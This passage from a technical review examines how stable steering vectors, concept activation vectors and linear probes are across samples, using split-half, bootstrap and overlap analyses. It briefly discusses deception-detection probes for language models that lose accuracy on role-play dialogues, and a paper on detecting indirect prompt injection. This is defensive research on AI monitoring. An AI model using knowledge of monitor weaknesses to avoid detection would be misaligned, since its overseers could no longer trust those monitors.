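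Raju ran that test with a related measure, the average cosine between the shifts of individual cells and their mean shift. After allowing for the size of the effect, this measure did not predict how well two guides for the same gene agreed. The rank correlation was 0.006 over 104 genes in one dataset, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.23. That interval allows for a modest relationship, but the result does not support treating consistency among cells as evidence that another guide would agree. For contrast pairs, the equivalent of a second guide would be a new set of topics and writers.

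A split-half comparison cannot detect errors that both halves share. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* puts each speaker in only one half, so no voice contributes to both estimates of an emotion's direction. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) does the same with patients. It estimates one direction for the cost of false negatives and another for the cost of false positives, then compares the cosine between them with each direction's split-half agreement.

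That is a better reference than 1, but the sample sizes have to match. The paper presents the split-half figure as the similarity expected at the observed sample size, but each half contains only half the patients. If the cosine between the two cost directions comes from all the training patients, the reference is too low. For example, if the split-half agreement is 0.60, two estimates of the same direction, each from a full-size sample, would have a cosine of 0.75. A cosine of 0.62 between the cost directions would then look like complete agreement, although it is well below 0.75.

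Sample size also limits comparisons between studies. Zeng and colleagues found split-half cosines of at least 0.91 for all their steering vectors except the emotion and spatial vectors computed from images in two models, which ranged from 0.45 to 0.84. The 0.91 is higher than every agreement figure in the three-language table, but it comes from sentences built to differ in one word. The two halves of such a set share sentence patterns, so the 0.91 is weak evidence of how much the vectors would change with more varied sentences.

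### Bootstrap stability is on another scale

A bootstrap sample consists of n pairs drawn with replacement from the original n, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. On average, a sample includes about 63% of the original pairs. Bootstrap stability is the average cosine between the full-sample direction and the directions estimated from many such samples. It has the advantage over splitting that every direction is estimated from n pairs rather than n/2, but the drawback that each bootstrap sample is drawn from the same pairs that produced the full-sample direction.

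The size of the resulting inflation follows from the noise model for a difference of means. The calculation is original rather than a published result. Let S = ‖δ‖² and N = tr(Σ)/n, so that r = S/(S + N). The full-sample estimate is v = δ + e, with an expected squared length of S + N. A bootstrap estimate varies around v, not around δ:

v* = v + e*.

The new error e* averages zero over the resamples. Its expected squared length is close to N, because the spread of the sampled pairs is an estimate of Σ. The expected dot product of v and v* is therefore S + N, and the expected squared length of v* is S + 2N. Bootstrap stability b is then

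b ≈ (S + N) / √((S + N)(S + 2N)) = √((S + N) / (S + 2N)) = 1/√(2 − r).

If the pairs contain no signal, S is 0 and b is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The two directions agree because both contain the original sampling error e. Solving for r gives r = 2 − 1/b², and applying the Spearman–Brown formula for half the sample gives an expected split-half agreement of 2b² − 1.

| Bootstrap stability | Split-half agreement | r at the full sample size | Cosine with the true direction |
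|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A bootstrap stability of 0.80 therefore implies an r of only about 0.44. The E2B sentiment direction for Yoruba is barely reproducible, with a split-half value of 0.10 compared with 0.85 for English. Their bootstrap stabilities would be about 0.74 and 0.96, which could make the Yoruba direction seem fair and the English one excellent.

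The conversion assumes independent pairs and noise spread over many dimensions. If all the noise lay along a single line, two directions could only be identical or opposite, and the no-signal average would be 0.5 instead of 0.71. Researchers can measure the no-signal value for their own data by randomly reversing the sign of each pair's difference, as in the coin-toss comparison by Luo and colleagues, and then bootstrapping the reversed pairs. When pairs come in groups, researchers should resample whole groups, because resampling single pairs treats four messages about one topic as four independent pieces of evidence.

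Some researchers compare the directions from two bootstrap samples with each other instead of with the full-sample direction. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), a paper on detecting instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input, does this for classifier weights, with 200 resamples of each dataset. For a difference of means, the expected cosine would be (S + N)/(S + 2N), which is b² and equals 0.5 for pure noise.

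The paper also compares weights from resamples of two different datasets, which share no sampling error. If the two datasets had the same true direction and equal noise, the expected cosine between them would be S/(S + 2N), which is r times the cosine within a dataset. At r = 0.5, the cosines would be 0.67 within each dataset and 0.33 between them, so a gap of this kind doesn't show that the datasets need different directions. With very large datasets, r is close to 1 and the gap is small. The algebra is only approximate for a trained classifier.

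Bootstrapping the test data measures how much a probe's accuracy varies with the choice of test examples. Said and colleagues resampled evaluation topics to put an interval around each probe's accuracy, leaving the trained probe unchanged. A narrow interval therefore does not show whether retraining would give the same weights.

### Subsets of a larger reference sample

Inflation also arises when a researcher checks a direction from n pairs against a reference direction from M pairs that include those n. The errors overlap because the subset contributes a share n/M of the reference. With T = tr(Σ), the same noise model gives

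cosine ≈ √((S + T/M) / (S + T/n)).

Without any signal, the cosine between the direction estimated from n pairs and the direction estimated from all M pairs is √(n/M), or 0.45 for 100 pairs out of 500 and 0.71 for 250 out of 500. The cosine is exactly 1 at n = M, so a plot of it against n rises to 1 even when the data are pure noise. Levelling off near the right-hand end of the plot is therefore not evidence of convergence.

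Suppose directions estimated from two separate sets of 20 pairs have an expected cosine of 0.40. A direction estimated from 20 pairs then has an expected cosine of 0.54 with one estimated from 80 other pairs. If the 80 pairs include the original 20, the expected cosine is 0.74.

A common measure of consistency is the n = 1 case, which compares each individual difference with the mean of all M differences. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* averages the cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector computed from all the pairs, and Raju's measure for cells has the same form. Because each difference is part of the mean it is compared with, pure noise gives an average cosine of about 1/√M. Raju's sample sizes range from 50 to 100 cells, for which this value is 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

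For large M, the measure approaches √(S/(S + T)), which depends only on the size of the mean shift relative to the spread of individual shifts. If the spread is similar for every gene, ranking genes by consistency will nearly reproduce their ranking by effect size. Raju found this in six datasets, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.98. A high average cosine between pair differences and their mean also indicates a strong contrast, but the mean can still be reliable when the average cosine is low if there are enough pairs.

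### The 0.8 threshold for moral directions

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used bootstrap stability to decide which directions to trust. The study covers the six categories of moral judgment from Moral Foundations Theory in psychology, including care, fairness and loyalty. Each category had 32 training pairs, each made up of a moral sentence and a matched neutral one. Reblitz-Richardson drew 200 bootstrap samples at each of the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B, an open model, and called a direction stable if the bootstrap directions had an average cosine above 0.8 with the full-data direction.

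The averages ran from 0.740 to 0.852, and 70 of the 96 combinations of category and layer passed. In the larger OLMo-2 7B, 110 of 192 passed. If these directions were differences of means, the threshold would correspond to an r of 0.44 and the highest average, 0.852, to an r of 0.62. Directions from separate halves of 16 pairs would then agree at about 0.28 at the threshold and 0.45 at the highest average.

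But these directions were the weight vectors of probes, which Reblitz-Richardson trained for 50 passes without a penalty on large weights or a fixed random seed. On the same data, difference-of-means directions had average cosines of only 0.67 to 0.72 with the probe directions, so a conversion derived for one estimator may not hold for the other.

The true reliability could be lower than the conversion implies because of how the probes handle repeated pairs. A bootstrap sample of 32 pairs contains about 20.4 distinct pairs on average. A difference of means counts a pair each time it appears, but a classifier that already separates the classes changes little when an example is repeated. If repeats had no effect and the probe otherwise behaved like an average, each bootstrap sample would act as a subset of about 20 of the 32 pairs. The no-signal value would then be √(20.4/32), or 0.80, which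 equals the threshold. Most of the probes classified at least 15 of 16 held-out sentences correctly, so they are not pure noise, but their bootstrap stability alone would not show that.

In the study, resampling lowered the cosines between moral categories less than the noise model predicts. Resampling adds noise to both directions in each comparison, so under the model their cosine should be multiplied by the product of the two bootstrap stabilities. At layer 7, where the six stabilities average 0.82, the mean cosine between categories should have fallen from 0.26 to about 0.18, but it fell only to 0.24. The unfixed seed is one possible reason. Random variation between refits would lower every cosine with the full-data direction, but it already affects the original cosines between categories, so resampling would not lower those again. In that case, the conversion underestimates how reproducible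 the probes are across samples. Training probes on separate halves of the pairs would measure this directly.

The answer affects the study's main finding that the categories have distinct but related directions. The conversion gives an r of 0.52 for a stability of 0.82. If that r is correct, a cosine of 0.26 between two estimates would correspond to a cosine of 0.50 between the true directions. The categories would still be distinct, but much more closely related than the measured cosine suggests.

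Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes for 15 kinds of moral dilemma, with 16 training pairs each, and lowered the threshold to 0.7 because the samples were smaller. Of 240 combinations of dilemma and layer, 239 passed. But pure noise gives about 0.72 for a difference of means from 16 pairs, so a threshold of 0.7 would accept directions with no signal. The value for pure noise hardly depends on the number of pairs, so a smaller sample doesn't justify a lower threshold.

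### Stable directions in a large sample

The conversion matters little when bootstrap stability is close to 1. In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress molecules into 256 numbers and used linear regression to find a direction for each of 15 chemical properties. They refitted every direction on 100 bootstrap samples, and the median cosine with the original direction was close to 1 for nearly all properties. The training set had 635,522 molecules, about 2,500 per dimension, so there was very little sampling noise.

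These directions were still confounded with length, as in the Yoruba messages. The network reads each molecule as a string of tokens, and larger molecules need longer strings. The number of heavy atoms (all atoms except hydrogen) had a rank correlation of 0.976 with string length, and its direction was strongly aligned with the direction for length. Elabid and colleagues warn that bootstrap stability is not evidence that a direction is free of such confounds. They also removed the part of each property that string length and three other string statistics could predict, then refitted the directions. The new directions were still highly stable but remained more closely aligned with the string statistics than random directions were.

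## How many examples does a stable direction need?

The number of pairs needed for a stable difference of means depends on n₀, the number at which two independent estimates have an expected cosine of one half. Researchers don't know n₀ before collecting data, but they can estimate it by measuring agreement at several sample sizes. The same measurements test whether the Spearman–Brown formula holds for real activations.

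### A thousand stories per concept

The largest such study is by Scherbakov and colleagues. For each of their 1,036 concept pairs, two language models wrote 1,000 stories about the concept and 1,000 about its opposite, in five languages and ten genres. The corpus cost about $500. To produce matched pairs of stories, the writing model first invented a set-up with a protagonist and some shared constraints, then wrote one story for each side, or pole, of the contrast. The researchers ran the stories through versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b, averaged the activations over each story after its first 50 tokens, and computed the difference between the two poles' means.

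They measured how well two independently computed vectors agree and how well one vector classifies new stories. They measured classification with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Projecting each new story onto the direction gives it a score. Every concept story is then paired with every opposite story, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the concept story scores higher. If three concept stories score 4, 3 and 1 and three opposite stories score 2, 0 and −1, the concept story scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

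The table lists the medians over all concept pairs, with ranges across the three models. The second column is a Spearman–Brown prediction from the agreement at 8 stories.

| Stories per pole | Predicted agreement | Measured agreement | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | – | 0.39–0.47 | 0.81–0.93 |
| 128 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.985–0.997 |
| 250 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.988–0.990 | – |
| 500 | 0.976–0.982 | 0.994–0.995 | – |

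A vector estimated from 8 stories per pole already classifies well, although its expected angle to the true direction is about 50°. Adding more stories improves AUROC slightly. In Llama and Gemma, the median concept pair needed 64 stories to come within 0.005 of its AUROC at 128 stories. In Qwen, half the pairs still gained more than 0.005 between 64 and 128 stories.

### Why the prediction fails at 250 and 500

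The formula correctly predicts the agreement at 128 stories to two decimal places, a demanding test because the sample grew sixteenfold. It fails at 500 stories, where it predicts a cosine about 0.02 below 1 and the measured cosine is 0.005 to 0.006 below 1. The difference in cosine is small, but the predicted shortfall is roughly four times the measured one.

Scherbakov and colleagues used the same layer of each model throughout (22 in Qwen, 14 in Llama and 22 in Gemma), so a change of layer can't be the reason. But they did change how they sampled the stories. For the vectors from up to 128 stories, they sampled the two poles independently, so one pole might have a Russian diary where the other had a Spanish news report. For the sets of 250 and 500, they kept every story with its matched opposite.

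Matching each story with an opposite that has the same language, genre and set-up lowers the noise. Let s be the noise from these shared features, and let a and b be the noise specific to each story. In a matched pair, s cancels, so the noise variance of the difference is Var(a) + Var(b). With independent sampling, the two stories have different values of s, which adds 2Var(s). The benefit comes from which texts are chosen, since a given set of texts produces the same vector whether or not they are paired.

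The figures fit this explanation. With independent sampling, the agreement at 8 stories implies an n₀ of 9 to 13, and the agreement at 128 gives almost the same range. With matched pairs, the agreement at both 250 and 500 implies an n₀ of 2.5 to 3. Starting from 0.988–0.990 at 250, Spearman–Brown predicts 0.994–0.995 at 500, which is the measured range. The formula therefore fails only when it is used to predict from one sampling design to the other.

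If matching accounts for the whole gap, it helped as much as using about four times as many stories would have, and about three quarters of the noise variance was shared. This is an inference, because the researchers did not compare the two designs at the same sample size. The corpus also covered five languages and ten genres, so matching had more variation to cancel than it would in most contrast sets.

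### Slow concepts and the eight-story pilot

Some concepts need far more data than the median. Scherbakov and colleagues ranked the pairs by dividing each pair's stories into four sets of 250, computing a vector from each set, and averaging the six cosines between the vectors. All five pairs on uniformity and diversity, and all five on leadership archetypes, were in the fastest third to stabilize in every model. All six pairs on honour and shame were in the slowest third, along with at least six of the seven classical moral dilemmas. Truthfulness against lying, loyalty against betrayal, egoism against altruism, and goal alignment against goal misgeneralization were in the slowest 5% in every model. Safety researchers particularly want to measure several of these concepts.

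The ranking was nearly the same across models, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96. All three models processed the same stories, so the texts may explain much of this similarity. Vectors converged more slowly when the two poles had more similar word frequencies, with a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.65 in absolute value. Story length hardly mattered. In the noise model, two poles that share most of their words would tend to have a smaller mean difference δ, and therefore a larger n₀. Fast convergence may then reflect an obvious difference in word choice rather than a clear representation of the concept.

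The researchers also found that a pilot with 8 stories per pole ranks the concept pairs fairly well by how closely their 250-story vectors agree. The rank correlation between the AUROC of an 8-story vector and that agreement was 0.77 to 0.82. It fell to 0.49–0.66 with 128 stories, because almost every pair then had an AUROC near 1. But each 8-story AUROC was averaged over eight draws of 8 stories and tested on 25 further stories per pole, so the pilot used up to 89 stories per pole. A researcher with only 8 per pole would get a noisier ranking.

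A ranking also doesn't give a sample size, but a pilot with matched pairs can be used to estimate n₀, which is tr(Σ)/‖δ‖². The average dot product between the differences of two distinct pairs estimates ‖δ‖², and the average squared length of a single difference estimates ‖δ‖² + tr(Σ). If these averages are 2 and 50, n₀ is about (50 − 2)/2 = 24. In a very small pilot, the first average is unreliable and may even be negative, in which case more pairs are needed to estimate n₀.

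### Convergence towards a 500-pair reference

Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tests how quickly steering vectors converge as examples are added, using 36 datasets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Each question has one answer that matches the behaviour and one that does not. Braun appended each answer in turn and recorded the activation at the answer token in layer 13 of Llama-2-7b-Chat. He computed a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations per dataset, drew random subsets of 15 to 150 of the same pairs, and compared each subset's vector with the reference. He ran 25 trials at each subset size.

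For most datasets, the cosine similarity with the reference direction exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most datasets and used 250 in the other experiments.

The subset is part of the reference, so these cosines are higher than the agreement between two independent samples. If c is the cosine with a reference of M pairs, the overlap formula can be solved for n₀:

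n₀ = (1 − c²) / (c²/n − 1/M).

A cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs gives an n₀ of 31, which means that two independent sets of 100 pairs would agree at 0.76. A cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs gives an n₀ of 24 and an agreement of 0.86. A dataset that only just reached 0.95 at 150 pairs would have an agreement of 0.91 at 250 pairs. Most datasets did better than these thresholds, so their agreement would be at least this high, but a minority did worse. Using 250 pairs therefore seems reasonable for most of the datasets, but 150 pairs is a less secure choice than a cosine of 0.95 suggests.

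The error bars understate how much the results would vary with fresh data, because they show the spread over 25 overlapping subsets. Two random subsets of 150 pairs share 45 pairs on average.

Braun also found that vectors converged faster on the datasets where steering worked better, and attributed this to closer agreement among the individual pair differences. The noise model supports this explanation, but in that model closer agreement almost automatically means faster convergence, because both measure n₀. The second result therefore adds little independent evidence to the first.

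### When behaviour levels off

Some researchers choose a sample size by tracking the effect of steering rather than the direction itself. In *VSPO* (2026), a paper on training models with the help of steering vectors, a score for expertise rose quickly over the first 100 to 150 contrast pairs and then began to level off. The noise model predicts a similar pattern. For a concept with an n₀ of 30, the cosine with the true direction is 0.91 at 150 pairs, and doubling the sample raises it only to 0.95. If the steering effect depends mainly on the vector's component along the true direction, the extra pairs will add little to it. But the same doubling cuts the expected disagreement between two independent vectors almost in half, from 0.17 to 0.09, so a flat steering curve doesn't establish that the direction has settled.

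*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering improved with more examples, even though the average difference between positive and negative activations became shorter. Sampling noise produces this shortening because it lengthens estimates from small samples the most. With an n₀ of 30, a vector from 10 pairs is about twice its true length, while one from 270 pairs is only about 5% too long. In the same experiment, vectors from small datasets worked best at low steering strengths. Unless the vectors were rescaled to a common length, their extra length would partly explain this result too.

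### More random examples, with the concept examples fixed

A concept activation vector is the weight vector of a linear classifier trained to separate examples of a concept, such as striped textures, from randomly chosen examples. Labelled concept examples are scarce, typically about 50 per concept in one widely used image collection, but random images are practically unlimited. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Julia Wenkmann and Damien Garreau therefore study what happens when the number of concept examples, n, stays fixed and the number of random examples, N, grows.

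Their main theorem concerns logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. If β_N is the weight vector from N random examples and β_∞ is its limit, then

√N (β_N − β_∞) → Normal(0, C)

for some fixed covariance matrix C. With a further technical condition, the variance of every weight falls as 1/N, so ten times as many random examples give a tenth of the variance. The theorem requires the random examples to lie on all sides of the concept examples' mean and to have few extreme values. It also assumes that the weight vector converges, so what it establishes is the speed of convergence.

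The proof also shows that the classifier converges to the β for which a weighted average of the random examples equals x̄ − (λ/n)β, where x̄ is the mean of the n concept examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Each random example z has a weight proportional to e^(β·z), so examples further along β count for more. The concept examples affect the limit only through their mean and number, so even unlimited random examples can't correct an unrepresentative concept set. Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of concept examples and found that larger concept sets generally made the vectors more stable.

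The theorem applies to large N, and the measured curves are less uniform. For one layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, the researchers varied N from 10 to 300 and fitted a curve a/N + b to the total variance of the weights.

| Estimator | a | b | Share of b at N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24 | 0.011 | about 30% |
| Logistic regression | 7.71 | 0.100 | about 80% |
| Support vector machine | 3.01 | 0.488 | about 98% |

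If the variance decayed purely as 1/N, b would be zero. For a difference of means, the 1/N rule is exact at every N, and b is small. For the support vector machine, the fitted variance falls only from about 0.79 to 0.50 as N grows thirtyfold. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute slow convergence in some settings to their results being asymptotic. That may be right, but if so, the 1/N rule is a poor approximation for the support vector machine at the sample sizes they tested.

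### A stable vector with an unstable score

Researchers often use a concept activation vector to compute a TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) score. For each image of a class, say zebras, they calculate how much the network's zebra score would rise if its activations moved slightly along the vector. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which the zebra score would rise. A TCAV score near 1 suggests that stripes push the network towards "zebra", and one near 0.5 suggests no consistent effect.

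The variance of each sensitivity falls as 1/N, but the score uses only its sign. If an image's sensitivity is exactly zero under the limiting vector, then at any finite N it is equally likely to be positive or negative, however small the fluctuations become. If 20 of 100 zebra images were in this position and all changed sign together, the score would take one of two values 0.2 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.1, at every N.

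Wenkmann and Garreau observed that the variance of the score first fell and then levelled off in many settings, and they offer these borderline images as an intuitive explanation. In the ResNet-50 layer with logistic regression, the fitted floor is 0.0013, a standard deviation of about 0.04. A floor is permanent only if some images have a limiting sensitivity of exactly zero. Images that are only close to zero eventually settle on a sign, though perhaps only at sample sizes far beyond 300.

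Their remedy is to average the scores from several runs, as the original TCAV method recommends. With R random examples divided into s separate sets, each run uses R/s of them. If the variance of one score is a/N + b, the variance of the average is

a/R + b/s.

More runs reduce only the second term, which is why averaging helps where larger samples do not. With the fitted values for that layer and 2,000 random examples, going from 10 runs to 40 lowers the variance from about 0.00015 to 0.00005. The direction itself does not gain in the same way, because averaging the s difference-of-means vectors gives exactly the vector that all R examples would give in one run. For stable directions, the researchers therefore recommend a difference of means with the largest feasible N.

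Noise in small runs also pulls the average score towards 0.5, and adding more runs of the same size doesn't remove this bias. For example, an image whose limiting sensitivity is positive but only one standard deviation from zero counts as positive in about 84% of runs, so it adds 0.84 to the average instead of 1. All the runs also share the same concept examples.

### Why no single sample size suits every concept

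Reaching an agreement of 0.90 takes 9n₀ pairs, and reaching 0.95 takes 19n₀. The published figures imply very different totals.

| Data | n₀ | Pairs for 0.90 | Pairs for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scherbakov and colleagues, median concept, matched stories | 2.5–3 | 23–27 | 48–58 |
| The same concept, poles sampled independently | 9–13 | 80–115 | 170–240 |
| Said and colleagues, English sentiment, smallest Gemma | 5 | 50 | 100 |
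| Braun, a dataset with a cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs | 31 | 280 | 590 |
| Said and colleagues, Yoruba sentiment, smallest Gemma | 270 | 2,400 | 5,100 |

Even at the lower end of the Yoruba interval, where n₀ is about 70, reaching 0.90 would take more than 600 pairs. Some of the variation comes from the concepts and some from the method. Averaging over the tokens of a story several hundred words long presumably gives a steadier activation than using a single answer token, so the amount of evidence in one pair differs between studies. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the layer and the scaling of the activations also changed the variance, and they advise recalibrating sample sizes for each new model or layer.

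A direction's stability also depends on how many different speakers or writing models the examples come from. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, directions for happiness from two separate groups of five speakers had a cosine of 0.60. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.75 for groups of ten speakers, but this prediction does not apply to doubling the recordings from the same five. Scherbakov and colleagues also compared vectors from the two writing models, using 500 stories per pole from each. The median cosine was about 0.87, compared with at least 0.994 between two halves of the same size that each mixed stories from both models. Sampling noise explains almost none of that gap, so a thousand more stories from either model would leave it nearly unchanged.

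## Why can an accurate probe have an unstable direction?

A difference of means becomes more stable at a predictable rate as examples are added, because it is computed from averages. The stability of a trained probe's weight vector is harder to predict. Training adjusts the weights to separate the two classes, and many different vectors may do this about equally well. A probe's direction can therefore change a lot from one training set to the next while its accuracy stays almost the same.

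### Opposite weights, equal accuracy

Changing a probe's weight on a coordinate that barely varies can turn its direction a lot while hardly affecting its accuracy. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first has class means of 1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. The second is unrelated to the class and has a standard deviation of 0.01. The weight vector (1, 0) ignores the second coordinate and has an AUROC of 0.998. The vector (1, 10) is 84° away from it but still has an AUROC of 0.997, because the second coordinate adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1 to scores whose class means are 2 apart. The vector (1, −10) also has an AUROC of 0.997, although its cosine with (1, 10) is −0.98.

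A probe can easily end up with such weights by chance. In this example, a least-squares probe fitted without a penalty to 30 labelled activations typically puts about ten times as much weight on the second coordinate as on the first. The sign of the second coordinate's weight depends on the sample, so two researchers with separate samples could report nearly opposite directions and the same accuracy.

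A probe's accuracy is also weak evidence about its direction when the classes are far apart. If the class means are eight standard deviations apart and the spread is equal in all directions, projecting onto a vector 60° away from the difference of means still leaves them four standard deviations apart, for an AUROC of 0.998.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared the difference of means with the weights of a logistic regression probe in the small model Qwen3-0.6B, using 200 questions that call for reasoning and 200 that call for recalling a fact. Both directions reached an AUROC of 1.00 at their best layers. The cosine between them averaged 0.85 over the model's 28 layers and fell to about 0.73–0.75 near layer 15, where both already classified almost perfectly. Nabi treats the average of 0.85, an angle of 32°, as evidence that both methods found much the same structure. That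 is reasonable in a space of 1,024 dimensions, but the task was so easy that a classifier using only word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.991, so a perfect score did little to narrow down the direction.

### Weights and activation patterns

A weight vector specifies how to compute the probe's score. It does not show how activations change when the score goes up. For that we need the activation pattern,

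a = Cov(h) w,

where Cov(h) is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of a is the covariance between one coordinate and the score w·h. In the two-coordinate example, the variances are 1.25 (which includes the distance between the classes) and 0.0001. The weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) then have the patterns (1.25, 0.001) and (1.25, −0.001), which are practically the same vector.

For two classes the pattern points along the difference of means. This is easiest to see for a least-squares probe without a penalty, whose weights are

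w = Cov(h)⁻¹ Cov(h, y),

where y is 1 for one class and 0 for the other. Multiplying by Cov(h) cancels the inverse and leaves Cov(h, y), which equals p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀). Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means and p is the share of examples in the first class. For logistic regression or a probe with a penalty, the result is only approximate.

Weights and patterns can differ even with unlimited data. Suppose the first coordinate contains the class signal plus some noise, and the second contains the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first removes the noise, so the best weights are (1, −1). But the second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so the difference of means and the pattern both lie along the first axis, 45° from the weights. A low cosine between a probe's weights and the difference of means therefore does not by itself show that the probe's direction is unstable.

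In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) measured how much weights and patterns differ and how stable each is. They took activations from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, and inserted them one at a time into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labeled an activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. They trained logistic regression probes to tell the two kinds apart on 25 reasoning tasks, at three layers of Llama 3.1 8B and three of Qwen 2.5 7B, for a total of 150 probes.

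The pattern and the difference of means were almost identical, with a median cosine of 0.99 in both models. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. To measure stability, the researchers divided each task's questions into five groups and trained each probe five times, leaving out a different group each time. They then compared the two least similar versions of each probe. The median cosine between those versions was 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen for the weights, and 0.99 for both the pattern and the difference of means.

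A cosine of 0.82 sounds respectable, but the training sets overlap. Each contains four folds, and any two share three of them, or 75% of the examples. An average of pure noise would therefore give a cosine of about 0.75. More generally, if two estimates with reliability r share 75% of their data, the noise model for averages gives

cosine ≈ 0.75 + 0.25r.

By this formula, the 0.99 for the difference of means corresponds to an r of 0.96, while 0.82 and 0.84 correspond to 0.28 and 0.36. The conversion is only rough for the weights because a probe isn't an average, and every figure is somewhat low because it comes from the least similar pair. Still, the results suggest that probes trained on entirely different questions would be much less similar than the published cosines imply.

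The probes' accuracy varied far less than their weights. At the middle of the three layers, AUROC on held-out questions averaged 0.84 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, and the median standard deviation across folds was 0.011. In Said and colleagues' split-half comparisons, which avoid the problem of overlap, differences of means were also more stable than probe weights every time.

Two choices in fitting the probes may have lowered the cosines between their weights. Mehrafarin and Konstas chose the strength of the penalty separately for each training set, from eight values between 0.0001 and 1,000, so two versions of a probe may differ in their penalty as well as their questions. They also standardized each coordinate before training, then divided each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation to return to the original scale. This division enlarges the weights on coordinates that barely vary.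 In the two-coordinate example, (1, 10) and (1, −10) have a cosine of −0.98 on the original scale but 0.98 on the standardized one, so a cosine between weight vectors is hard to interpret unless the researcher states the scale.

### Comparing scores instead of vectors

The covariance-weighted cosine avoids this dependence on scale. For two weight vectors u and v it is

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv),

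where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on some chosen dataset. The numerator is the covariance between the scores u·h and v·h, and the terms under the root are the variances of those scores. The whole expression is therefore the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, this weighted cosine predicted the AUROC of transferred truth probes much better than the plain cosine did (an R² of 0.98 against 0.56). Each data point is an ordered pair of datasets, A and B. The researchers use a probe trained on A to classify the statements in B, and compare its weights with those of a probe trained on B. In simulations with five kinds of data, the weighted cosine always had an R² of at least 0.95, while that of the plain cosine fell as low as 0.01.

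Much of this success follows from the algebra. Because the covariance matrix and the second probe both come from B, Σw_B is roughly that probe's activation pattern and points along B's difference of means, δ_B. The numerator w_AᵀΣw_B is then proportional to w_A·δ_B, the gap between the first probe's average scores on B's true and false statements. Dividing the numerator by the spread of those scores gives a measure of how well the first probe separates B's classes, up to a factor that depends only on B. AUROC measures nearly the same thing. The comparison shows that plain cosine is a poor guide to transfer, but a high weighted cosine nearly restates good transfer, so it adds little independent evidence that two domains share a truth direction.

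The measure compares scores on one distribution of activations rather than the vectors themselves, so its result can change when the distribution does. The table uses the two-coordinate example again, with new data in which the second coordinate varies more.

| | Second coordinate's standard deviation: 0.01 | Second coordinate's standard deviation: 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of (1, 0) | 0.998 | 0.998 |
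| AUROC of (1, 10) or (1, −10) | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| Plain cosine of (1, 10) and (1, −10) | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| Weighted cosine of (1, 10) and (1, −10) | 0.98 | −0.52 |

The two probes are interchangeable on the original data, but on the new data their scores are negatively correlated and both classify badly. The plain cosine between them would have been a warning sign.

Real probes with similar accuracy on familiar data can also diverge on new data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on 742 role-playing dialogues in which a character has a reason to lie. When the probes averaged their scores over all tokens, difference of means and logistic regression both had an AUROC of 1.00 on held-out examples similar to the training data, but 0.65 and 0.71 respectively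 on the dialogues. When the probes scored only the last token, logistic regression did better than difference of means on the held-out examples (0.996 against 0.948) but worse on the dialogues (0.55 against 0.67). Which estimator did better on the dialogues depended on which tokens were scored, and accuracy on familiar data did not predict it.

The weighted cosine on the relevant texts is the right measure of whether two monitors will flag the same ones. It is unsuitable for supporting a claim that a particular vector represents deception, or for predicting the effect of adding that vector to the activations, because every coordinate matters in those cases.

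### What a penalty changes

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyse how an unpenalized probe comes to put its weight on directions that barely vary. They study regression probes, which predict a number rather than a class, and describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated. If the penalty is λ times the sum of the squared weights, then the weight on each component is

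w = c / (σ² + λ/n),

where c is the component's sample covariance with the target, σ² is its variance and n is the number of examples.

A component unrelated to the target still has a small c by chance. Without a penalty, dividing c by σ² magnifies this chance value most where σ is smallest, as in linear discriminant analysis. In the two-coordinate example, a penalty with λ/n = 0.01 reduces the second coordinate's weight about a hundredfold and the first's by less than 1%. This reduces the typical angle between the probe and the first axis from 84° to about 6°.

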